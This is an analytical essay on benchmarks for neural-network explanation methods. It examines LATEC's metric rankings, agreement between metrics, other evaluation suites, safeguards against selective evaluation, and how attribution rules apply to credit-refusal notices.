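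Klein and colleagues also recommend Expected Gradients because it depends little on its settings and does not require the user to choose a baseline value. Their test of settings only partly supports the first reason, because the amount of noise changed the method's scores for robustness, where it ranks first on images, and complexity, where it ranks last.

### Counting similar metrics once

The six robustness ranks of Expected Gradients on images are 9, 7 and 6 on the Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity and Continuity, and 1, 1 and 1 on the three relative stability metrics. Those three metrics rank methods almost identically, so the average of 4.2 counts one very good result three times. Averaging the three first and giving them one vote changes the result:

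Expected Gradients: (9 + 7 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 5.75

Guided backpropagation: (2 + 5 + 7 + 11.33) / 4 = 6.33

Klein and colleagues observe that the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity also produce similar rankings. In the last column of the table, that pair shares one vote too, which leaves three in total.

| Method | Six separate votes | Relative family counted once | Both groups counted once |
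|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4.2 | 5.75 | 5.0 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 5.5 | 6.75 | 6.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.5 | 6.75 | 5.7 |
| Raw attention | 6.5 | 8.75 | 8.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.0 | 6.33 | 7.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.3 | 6.67 | 8.6 |

Expected Gradients ranks first for robustness on images under all three ways of counting, so its lead does not depend on the triple vote. But the lead shrinks from 1.3 places to about 0.6 or 0.7, and a different method comes second each time. Guided backpropagation moves from seventh to second when only the relative family shares a vote.

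The same treatment changes the rankings more for faithfulness, where six of the 11 metrics remove or restore features in order of importance. If those six count as one metric, DeepLIFT SHAP still leads on images, with an average of 5.1. Expected Gradients falls from second to fourth, at 6.25, just behind Gradient×Input (6.1) and guided backpropagation (6.2). The average for relevance-filtered attention, which does well on several of the six, worsens from 7.5 to 9.8.

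There is no single correct way to group the metrics. ROAD and Deletion both remove pixels in order, but ROAD's way of filling the gaps can produce a very different ranking, so one could argue for counting it as a separate group.

### From one dataset or network to another

Klein and colleagues find that a method's average rank differs only slightly between datasets of the same kind, and conclude that a method chosen for one dataset can transfer well to a similar one. The small differences are weak evidence for this, because an average of 11 ranks varies little even when the ranks are random. If 17 methods were ranked at random, three such averages for one method would typically span about 2.5 places. A method's faithfulness averages on LATEC's three image datasets also span about 2.5 places.

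Correlations are more informative because they show whether the same methods do well on both datasets. The table gives correlations between the published faithfulness averages, which Klein and colleagues round to whole numbers.

| Datasets compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and aerial scenes | 0.72 |
| Retinal scans and aerial scenes | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and retinal scans | 0.49 |
| Adrenal and organ volumes | 0.83 |
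| Adrenal and vessel volumes | 0.23 |
| Organ and vessel volumes | 0.23 |
| Pairs of point-cloud datasets | 0.42 to 0.48 |

The image rankings carry over moderately across datasets. The volume rankings carry over from adrenal glands to organs but hardly at all to blood vessels. Occlusion, for example, has an average rank of 9 on the adrenal volumes, 5 on the organs and 13 on the vessels. The organ results are therefore little help in choosing a method for vessel scans.

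The rankings of some methods also depend on the type of network. On images, Grad-CAM++ ranks fourth of 14 methods for faithfulness on the convolutional networks but fourteenth of 17 on the transformer. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of different networks may represent different things, and recommend averaging the maps from several layers, although this can make the result less localised.

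LRP ties for first place in robustness on the convolutional image networks but comes fourteenth on the transformer. Its usual rules no longer preserve the total score as they pass it backwards through a transformer, so it needs different rules there. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend relevance-filtered attention instead of LRP for transformers.

### Images, volumes and point clouds

LIME has the worst average faithfulness rank of all the methods on images (14.7) and the best on point clouds (5.2), with 8.8 on volumes. Kernel SHAP also improves, from 14.3 on images to 7.0 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute both improvements to the lower dimension of point clouds and advise against using either method on high-dimensional data.

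LATEC's settings make this explanation doubtful. Both methods use only ten altered copies of each input. From these they have to estimate 196 attributions for an image but 1,024 for a point cloud, one per point, so the fitting problem is harder for point clouds. LATEC also switches from lasso to ridge regression for point clouds, which usually gives every point a nonzero attribution. That switch may account for part of the improvement.

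The small number of copies also complicates the finding that methods based on Shapley values perform very differently from one another. On images, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients lead in faithfulness and Kernel SHAP is second to last. Klein and colleagues conclude that users should try several such methods and not expect one to behave like another. This is sensible advice, but Kernel SHAP might have come closer to the other two with thousands of copies.

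Class activation maps do worse on volumes than on images. Grad-CAM's average rank for faithfulness worsens from 8.0 on images to 12.8 on volumes, where its maps look coarser and more blocky. Klein and colleagues attribute this to less accurate internal representations and to the enlargement of the maps in three dimensions, and they advise against using class activation maps on volumes.

#### Three identical columns

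On volumes, Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation produce identical rankings of the 17 methods. This is odd because the metrics have different formulas and their rankings differ on images and point clouds. Klein and colleagues print the same three columns in a January 2025 version of the paper.

The shared ranks also follow the order in which the table lists the methods. Six methods listed one after another, from LIME to Grad-CAM, have ranks 3 to 8, and four more, from DeepLIFT to raw attention, have ranks 13 to 16. Software can produce this pattern when it ranks many tied or missing scores in the order they appear. An error seems more likely than real agreement, but the ranks alone are not enough to establish the cause, and the paper does not discuss it.

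Leaving out the three columns changes the leaders for volumes.

| Method | Average over 11 metrics | Average over the other 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 5.8 (1st) | 5.8 (3rd) |
| Relevance-filtered attention | 6.2 (2nd) | 8.1 (9th) |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.7 (3rd) | 6.6 (4th) |
| Expected Gradients | 7.0 (4th) | 5.5 (2nd) |
| DeepLIFT | 7.2 (5th) | 5.0 (1st) |

If the columns are wrong, the error has lowered Expected Gradients' ranking, and correcting it would strengthen the recommendation for volumes. It would also raise the agreement between the metrics. Kendall's W is 0.18 with all 11 columns and 0.31 with the remaining eight. Random rankings across eight columns would give about 0.13.

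### Attention methods

Klein and colleagues find that attention methods are more robust than the other methods. On point clouds, the three attention methods rank first to third for robustness, and only the Continuity metric ranks them low, at 12th to 14th of 14. The faithfulness metrics disagree strongly about all three. On images, the ranks of relevance-filtered attention have a standard deviation of 6.0, more than the 4.9 expected from random ranks. Klein and colleagues consider the risk of selection bias highest for attention methods and call for closer study of how the metrics, attention methods and transformers interact.

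In the earlier example, two groups of three metrics put relevance-filtered attention at opposite ends of the ranking. That example used image data, and different metrics favour the method on other data.

| Metric | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| IROF | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| ROAD | 1 | 16 | 2 |
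| Sufficiency | 17 | 9 | 1 |

These reversals rule out the explanation that some metrics always favour attention maps, and may have more to do with the network than with the maps. Under IROF, the three attention methods rank 15th to 17th on images, 1st to 3rd on volumes and 12th to 14th on point clouds. Their scores come only from the transformer, so if transformers tend to score low on IROF for images and high for volumes, the attention methods will move as a group whatever their maps look like.

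Comparing all methods on the transformer alone avoids this problem. In that comparison, relevance-filtered attention ranks second for faithfulness on images, behind Expected Gradients, but eighth on volumes and joint last on point clouds. Its good result on images is therefore more reliable than the main table suggests.

### Why the metrics disagree

Klein and colleagues found two causes of disagreement between metrics. The first is that a metric may favour a method that works in a similar way. The metric Region Perturbation and the method Occlusion both alter square regions of a picture and record the change in output, and Region Perturbation ranks Occlusion third on images. Metrics that remove or restore small sets of pixels rank it much lower, at 12th (Insertion), 15th (Deletion) and 16th (Pixel Flipping). Occlusion gives similar attributions to all the pixels in a region, so its attributions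 cannot determine which of them should be removed or restored first.

In LATEC, the Occlusion method uses overlapping squares of 50 by 50 pixels, while the Region Perturbation metric uses blocks of 14 or 18 pixels a side. If the regions were the same size in both and did not overlap, the metric would practically repeat the method. Klein and colleagues say that the metric still tends to favour the method despite these differences.

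This explanation holds up poorly on the other kinds of data. On volumes, both procedures alter cubes, but Occlusion ranks only 14th of 17 under Region Perturbation. On point clouds, both move single points, so they are more alike than on images, but Occlusion ranks sixth of 14. Similar mechanics may explain the image result, but they do not guarantee a good rank.

The second cause of disagreement is that researchers designed some metrics to correct others. Pixel Flipping, Insertion and Deletion produce similar rankings, but ROAD, which fills in removed pixels more carefully, correlates negatively with them. Monotonicity Correlation also correlates negatively with Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate, whose shortcomings Klein and colleagues say it addresses.

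Klein and colleagues calculated these correlations from separate rankings for each dataset and network. Most of the negative correlations disappear in the final image ranking, which is computed from averaged scores.

| Metrics compared | Rank correlation, final image ranking |
|---|---|
| Insertion and Deletion | 0.81 |
| Pixel Flipping and Insertion | 0.78 |
| Pixel Flipping and Deletion | 0.75 |
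| ROAD and Insertion | 0.32 |
| ROAD and Pixel Flipping | 0.11 |
| ROAD and Deletion | −0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.26 |
| Monotonicity Correlation and Faithfulness Correlation | 0.23 |
| Monotonicity Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 |

ROAD still differs clearly from the three older removal metrics. The evidence of a difference is weaker for Monotonicity Correlation, because the two metrics it is meant to improve on barely agree with each other either.

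Klein and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use a diverse set of metrics, since a few similar ones can produce false agreement. But diversity does little to help when one metric is meant to correct another. If ROAD does fix a fault in Deletion, an evaluator should use ROAD and drop Deletion. Averaging their ranks would count Deletion's faulty ranking as valid evidence, and in LATEC the three older metrics together have three times ROAD's weight. If ROAD does not fix the fault, the evaluator has no reason to expect the average to be better than either metric alone.

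### What a random map would add

LATEC includes no map of random numbers and no network for which the correct attribution is known, so its ranks cannot show whether a method does better than a random map. Hooker and colleagues tested methods against a random ranking of pixels and found that Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse. LIME's average rank of 14.7 on images could be better or worse than a random map's, and so could the 5.2 that puts it first on point clouds. LIME has very little information to work with on point clouds, with only ten altered copies for 1,024 points, so its first place may be due more to the other methods or the metrics than to LIME.

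Klein and colleagues explain that they left out synthetic baselines because they set out only to compare methods. That is a reasonable scope, but including a random map would improve the comparison too. If several methods scored no better than random on a metric, their order on that metric would mean little.

Removal tests on aerial scenes show how this could happen. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI in Remote Sensing*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of a field in a satellite picture with a black rectangle, and the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the picture covered, the score was still 0.38. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence for a class often lies in one object, but a field can fill much of the frame, and any uncovered part may be enough for the network to recognize it.

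On a picture like this, a correct map and a random one could produce similar removal curves, and a ranking would still place one above the other. LATEC's image data include aerial scenes, and several of its faithfulness metrics replace pixels with black. Klotz and colleagues warn that faithfulness metrics share the weaknesses of methods like Occlusion and LIME on such scenes, and that complexity metrics are unreliable for classes that cover a large area.

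An evaluator could set the weights of a small network by hand, choose a definition of contribution, and work out the correct attribution. They could then check whether the method with the best average rank is also the closest to that attribution, which a comparison with a random map cannot show.

### A reuse on cancer scans

In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) applied LATEC's approach to a new task. They trained a convolutional network on PET and CT scans of 488 patients to predict the risk of recurrence or death, and used another 163 for testing. They ranked 13 explanation methods on 24 metrics, using LATEC's extensions for three-dimensional data. Six of the metrics measure plausibility, which LATEC leaves out.

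Expected Gradients again came first for robustness, with an average rank of 3.2, but 12th of 13 for faithfulness (7.7). DeepLIFT SHAP, which leads LATEC's faithfulness ranking on images, came 11th. The top three for faithfulness were ScoreCAM (4.5), Integrated Gradients (4.7) and DeepLIFT (4.7). ScoreCAM's first place also conflicts with LATEC's advice against using class activation maps for volumes.

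This is a fairly close comparison, because both studies used three-dimensional medical data and much of the same software. However, the new study tested only one network on one dataset, and that network predicts a continuous risk instead of a class. Its faithfulness metrics also disagreed about as much as random rankings would. The standard deviation of a method's ranks averaged 4.2, compared with 3.7 for random ranks from 1 to 13, so the new faithfulness order is no more secure than LATEC's. The order is also in doubt because several methods probably tied on some metrics and shared the better rank. Thirteen different ranks have a mean of 7, but the published faithfulness averages have a mean of only 5.9.

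Ma and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are the best choices for this task, partly because their maps match the tumour well. The input may partly explain this match. The network received the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and a mask in which doctors had outlined the tumour, so the tumour's voxels were brighter than in the scans alone. Gradient×Input tends to give brighter voxels larger attributions, as do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. These three methods had the best plausibility ranks.

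## What else can limit selective evaluation?

LATEC limits selective evaluation by running many metrics and publishing every rank. Other suites fix the data, the models or the whole procedure in advance, but each leaves some choices to the user.

Such suites are needed because researchers who propose an explanation method usually also choose its test. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues note in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* that some such researchers invent new metrics along with their methods. Naretto's team instead scored popular methods with one common set of metrics and tested whether the differences in average rank were significant.

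Common metrics can still favour a method. On a dataset of adult incomes, LIME beat SHAP on fidelity, which is how often a simple model built from the explanation predicts the same class as the original model. LIME scored 0.96 to 0.98 across the three models tested, against 0.61 to 0.88 for SHAP, and won on all three. But the evaluators measured LIME's fidelity on the same altered copies that LIME had used to fit its simple model, which gave it an advantage. When the metric was the correlation between attributions and changes in output, SHAP beat LIME for all three models, scoring 0.36 to 0.44 against 0.03 to 0.10.

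### What each suite fixes

Quantus is a software library of metrics for explanations of neural networks. Sithakoul and colleagues count 37 of them, including 12 for faithfulness, 12 for robustness and 3 for complexity, and note that some are versions of one another. A shared library helps different studies use the same formula under the same name. But Quantus comes with no published comparison of methods on reference datasets, so users choose the metrics, the data and how to combine the scores. There are 220 ways to choose three faithfulness metrics out of 12, so a larger library can make it easier to find a selection that favours a particular method.

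*OpenXAI* (2022) supplies datasets and trained models as well as metrics. Its leaderboards cover six tabular datasets, each with a neural network and a logistic regression model. A developer who uses these leaderboards cannot switch to a more favourable dataset, but can still tune a method to the public tests.

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies the same faithfulness metrics to images and text and to several kinds of network. This makes it harder to present a result for one kind of data as general.

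BEExAI, the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues, runs every step for tabular data, from preparing the dataset to comparing the methods. The table also includes DocXEval, a benchmark for models that read documents.

| Suite | Methods | Metrics | Data | Combining results and handling disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 16 | 37, on several criteria | The user's own | Left to the user |
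| *OpenXAI* | 6 | 11, for faithfulness, stability and fairness | Tabular | Publishes leaderboards and reports which methods do well on which quality |
| *M4* | Several | Faithfulness only | Images and texts | Has no other criteria to weigh against faithfulness |
| BEExAI | 8 | 9 (6 faithfulness, 1 robustness, 2 complexity) | About 50 tabular datasets | Counts how often each method comes first on each metric |
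| DocXEval | 13 | 17, on four criteria | 8 document datasets | Averages ranks, tests the differences and correlates the metrics |

These numbers change as the software changes, and they depend on what counts as a separate metric. The OpenXAI paper lists six methods and 11 metrics, but Sithakoul and colleagues later counted seven methods and 22 metrics. A study should therefore name the version of each library it used. For example, correcting the DeepLIFT fault in Captum changes a method's scores even though its name stays the same.

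BEExAI combines results by counting how often each method comes first, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On neural networks, Shapley sampling came first on more than 59% of the datasets under each of four faithfulness metrics, while Vanilla Gradient came first most often on infidelity, in 45% of cases. Some of these wins are tiny. On a dataset of diamond prices, Vanilla Gradient had the best infidelity, 0.098, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.100, and both scores varied by about 0.003 between random seeds. On Faithfulness Correlation, Shapley sampling scored 0.884 and Vanilla Gradient only 0.302. Each result counts as one win. Sithakoul and colleagues also count first and second places together because scores are often close, but this count still ignores how large the gaps are.

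BEExAI includes a check that LATEC lacks. It compares a method's attributions with random ones generated within the same range. Sithakoul and colleagues illustrate this with curves for the diamond data, but they do not rank the random attributions against the methods.

### DocXEval: explaining models that read documents

Saifullah and colleagues tested explanations on three tasks: sorting documents into types, labelling each word (for example, as part of a date or an address) and answering questions about a page. They used four transformers. BERT and RoBERTa use only the text, LiLT also uses the position of each word on the page, and LayoutLMv3 adds the page image. Of the 13 explanation methods, seven pass information backwards through the network, four alter the input and two use attention weights. Of the 17 metrics, nine measure faithfulness, four measure complexity, two measure robustness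 and two check formal properties such as completeness.

Every replacement for a missing feature has problems, so Saifullah and colleagues tested several candidates for each type of input, such as a mask token for words or the mean image for image patches. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features with each candidate, measured how much the model's performance fell, and chose the candidate with the smallest average fall. They reason that every candidate removes information, so a larger fall probably means that the altered input is unfamiliar to the model.

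This rule makes it harder to pick a convenient replacement, but it works only if the candidates remove about the same amount of information. A replacement that left every word unchanged would cause no fall, so the rule would choose it. The methods and the metrics also use the same chosen replacements, which may favour methods that need a baseline value.

Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, ahead of raw attention, Feature Ablation and Integrated Gradients, partly because of how the evaluation was designed. Feature Ablation removes one word or patch at a time and records the fall in output. Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation both compare attributions with the effects of the same removals, so Feature Ablation gets nearly perfect scores almost by definition. Occlusion works in a similar way but removes windows of neighbouring words. Both methods considerably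 outperformed the rest on these two metrics.

Many other differences in rank were not statistically significant. Saifullah and colleagues therefore advise testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

#### Which metrics agreed

The table shows how similarly the metrics ranked the methods. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of features and averages the squared gap between the sum of their attributions and the change in output.

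| Metrics compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Region Perturbation, the gap between the two removal curves, Faithfulness Estimate, Faithfulness Correlation and Sufficiency, with one another | Strong |
| Sensitivity-N with other faithfulness metrics | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation with Faithfulness Estimate | Weak |
| Infidelity and Monotonicity with other faithfulness metrics | None |
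| Entropy, Sparseness and the share of features above a threshold, with one another | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Effective Complexity (the version that runs the model) with those three | Very weak or none |

Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity and Monotonicity unreliable. Monotonicity gives an explanation a 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are restored from least to most important, and a 0 otherwise. One small dip is enough for a 0, so most explanations scored 0 and the metric could not rank them.

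The conclusion about infidelity applies only to the version tested, in which each change replaces all the features with noisy baseline values. That version mainly tests whether the attributions have the right total and barely tests how the total is divided among the features. This may be why nearly all the methods got almost the same score. Sensitivity-N is also a form of infidelity, with the same squared error, but it removes random sets of features, and it agreed moderately with other metrics.

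#### Compared with the results for images

Metrics have agreed much less on images. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) found minimal correlation between metrics for the same criterion and concluded that there is no basis for averaging them. In LATEC, the faithfulness metrics agreed about the three worst methods for images but hardly at all about the other 14.

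DocXEval is evidence that faithfulness metrics do not always disagree this much. One likely reason is that its settings are more uniform, since the five metrics that agreed strongly all remove or restore the same words and patches, using the same replacements. If so, some of the disagreement on images may come from the settings rather than the metrics' definitions. But the metrics could also agree because they share an error, such as a poor replacement. Most metrics also ranked the simple gradient methods low, and a few methods that consistently rank low raise the correlation between rankings, as they did in LATEC. An evaluator could separate these causes by repeating the DocXEval tests with a different replacement for each metric.

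Even where the metrics agreed about the best methods, those methods produced conflicting explanations. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of features in each explanation of how LayoutLMv3 sorted documents. With raw attention, up to 80% of these features came from the page image, while Integrated Gradients gave most importance to the text. Both methods rank among the top four for faithfulness, but a developer who used them to find out whether the model could do without the image would get opposite answers.

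### Procedures that limit choice

Whichever suite an evaluator uses, the simplest rule for limiting selective evaluation is to write down the metrics, settings, models and method of combining scores before computing any results. Klein and colleagues followed part of this rule when they finished tuning LATEC's metrics before analysing the rankings.

Sithakoul and colleagues made some of their choices after seeing results. For tasks that predict a number, such as a price, they ranked features by the absolute value of their attributions, partly because signed values had given "less satisfactory results" on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They also had a reason that didn't depend on the results, since a feature that lowers a predicted price can matter as much as one that raises it. But if an evaluator picks the version that produces the expected curve, the curve is no longer good evidence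 that the explanations are faithful. Sithakoul and colleagues could have made the choice on one dataset and kept it for the rest.

Saifullah and colleagues likewise rejected infidelity and Monotonicity after seeing the scores. The decision is easy to defend, because a metric that gives almost every method the same score cannot rank them, and they still published both rankings. A rule written beforehand, such as dropping any metric that gives 90% of explanations the same score, would have led to a similar decision about Monotonicity without leaving room for judgement. None of these studies compared results with and without such a commitment, so they do not show how much it would change the results.

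A second safeguard is to tune settings on some inputs and score the methods on others. Tuning can matter a lot, as *CLEVR-XAI* showed with the baseline image for Integrated Gradients. Saifullah and colleagues chose their replacements on the same test set that supplied their evaluation documents. This probably did little harm, because they judged the replacements by the model's performance, not by any explanation method's scores.

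Separate data protects only against settings that happen to suit particular inputs. If blur systematically favours LRP, it will do so on new images too. For the same reason, testing DeepFaith on new inputs did not remove the advantage it gained from being trained with the same metrics used to evaluate it.

Publishing every result makes selection easier to detect. Klein and colleagues printed all of LATEC's ranks, so readers can see the conflicting ranks of relevance-filtered attention and the identical columns for volumes. Averaging the ranks for each criterion would have hidden both.

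The most thorough remedy is to recompute the ranking under every defensible choice. The Mean Resilience Rank of Wickstrøm and colleagues does this for the settings of one metric, although its results were hard to reconcile with those of their own search for favourable settings. In a smaller test of this kind in DocXEval, Faithfulness Correlation and Sensitivity-N ranked the methods very similarly whether they removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, so one level might have been enough. But Barr and colleagues found that the best baseline for Integrated Gradients changed as PGI perturbed more features. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a setting matters for each metric and dataset.

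Trying every combination soon requires a lot of computation, since three options for each of seven choices make 3⁷ = 2,187 evaluations. Testing different ways of combining scores adds almost no computation, however, because they can reuse stored results. The evaluator can also report how often a conclusion holds instead of averaging the ranks again, as with the trios of metrics used to compare Expected Gradients with relevance-filtered attention. This shows readers how much the result depends on the selection, but someone still has to decide which metrics belong in the set.

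Computation time can also influence which metrics evaluators choose. When DocXEval explains the label of every word in a document, metrics that remove random features can reuse each altered document for all the words, and take about 10 to 13 milliseconds per explanation. Metrics that remove features in order of importance need a different order for every word, and take about 2,290 milliseconds. Evaluators with limited computing time have a good practical reason to leave out the slower metrics, but doing so may still change which explanation method ranks first.

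### Choosing a metric for a purpose: credit refusals

An evaluator can use a few metrics instead of many and justify them by the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit.

A lender's duty to explain a refusal dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. The lender must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use a particular method to select the reasons. In 2025, the regulator withdrew guidance on applying the duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

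The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain a refusal. They are also meant to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

#### How the bank's procedure ranks reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

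1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, which is its share of the difference in predicted risk of default, measured in log-odds, between the reference profile and the applicant.
4. Name the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

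Shanklin and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, the bank's procedure always selects the same reasons as a weighted version of Faithfulness Correlation. The procedure therefore implies a particular view of what makes a notice faithful, which can be compared with the law and its purposes.

#### What the setting supports

A reference profile close to the standard for approval has the clearest support. A notice explains why the lender refused an application, so the natural comparison is with someone who narrowly qualified. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation makes this comparison, which also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. That profile could point an applicant to a factor on which they already meet the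 standard for approval.

This is an argument from the purpose of the notices and not a legal requirement. The other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, so a lender could defend that choice too.

#### What stays open

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries.

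But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem, because the applicant may correct both. A third rule uses the same numbers to pick the pair with the largest combined effect.

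| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when corrected alone | Credit history, credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Late payments, and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

The second rule is the most useful for an applicant looking for a single error, and the third for one who can improve two things. But the second rule fails for some models. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, the rule assigns no credit to either factor, just as removing one feature at a time did with the max function.

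The law forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't specify which of these rules to use, and whether credit use is a principal reason depends on the rule. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why sharing out joint effects should determine what the applicant is told. They leave justifying other parts of the implied metric to future work.

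### Breadth or fit

A developer who releases a general explanation method does not know how people will use it, so they cannot choose a metric to suit a single purpose. Testing the method with many metrics can at least show where its rank depends on the metric. An average over LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics would be much less useful to a lender, who has to answer one question about one refusal in a notice, because it would combine tests that use different replacements and address different questions.

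Choosing by purpose gives an evaluator good reasons to exclude some metrics and settings, but it does not prevent selective evaluation alone. A lender that prefers to give innocuous reasons could try several reference profiles, look at the resulting notices and then justify the most convenient profile. The procedural rules are still needed. The lender should choose and justify the reference profile before seeing any notices, then apply that profile to every refusal.

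The two approaches work better together. The evaluator can use the purpose to narrow the options, then recompute the result under those that remain. For the applicant with four weaknesses, the lender could fix the reference near the approval standard and compare the notices from Shapley values and from single corrections. These two notices have no reason in common, so if the lender sends only one, it needs to be able to justify that choice to the applicant and the regulator.
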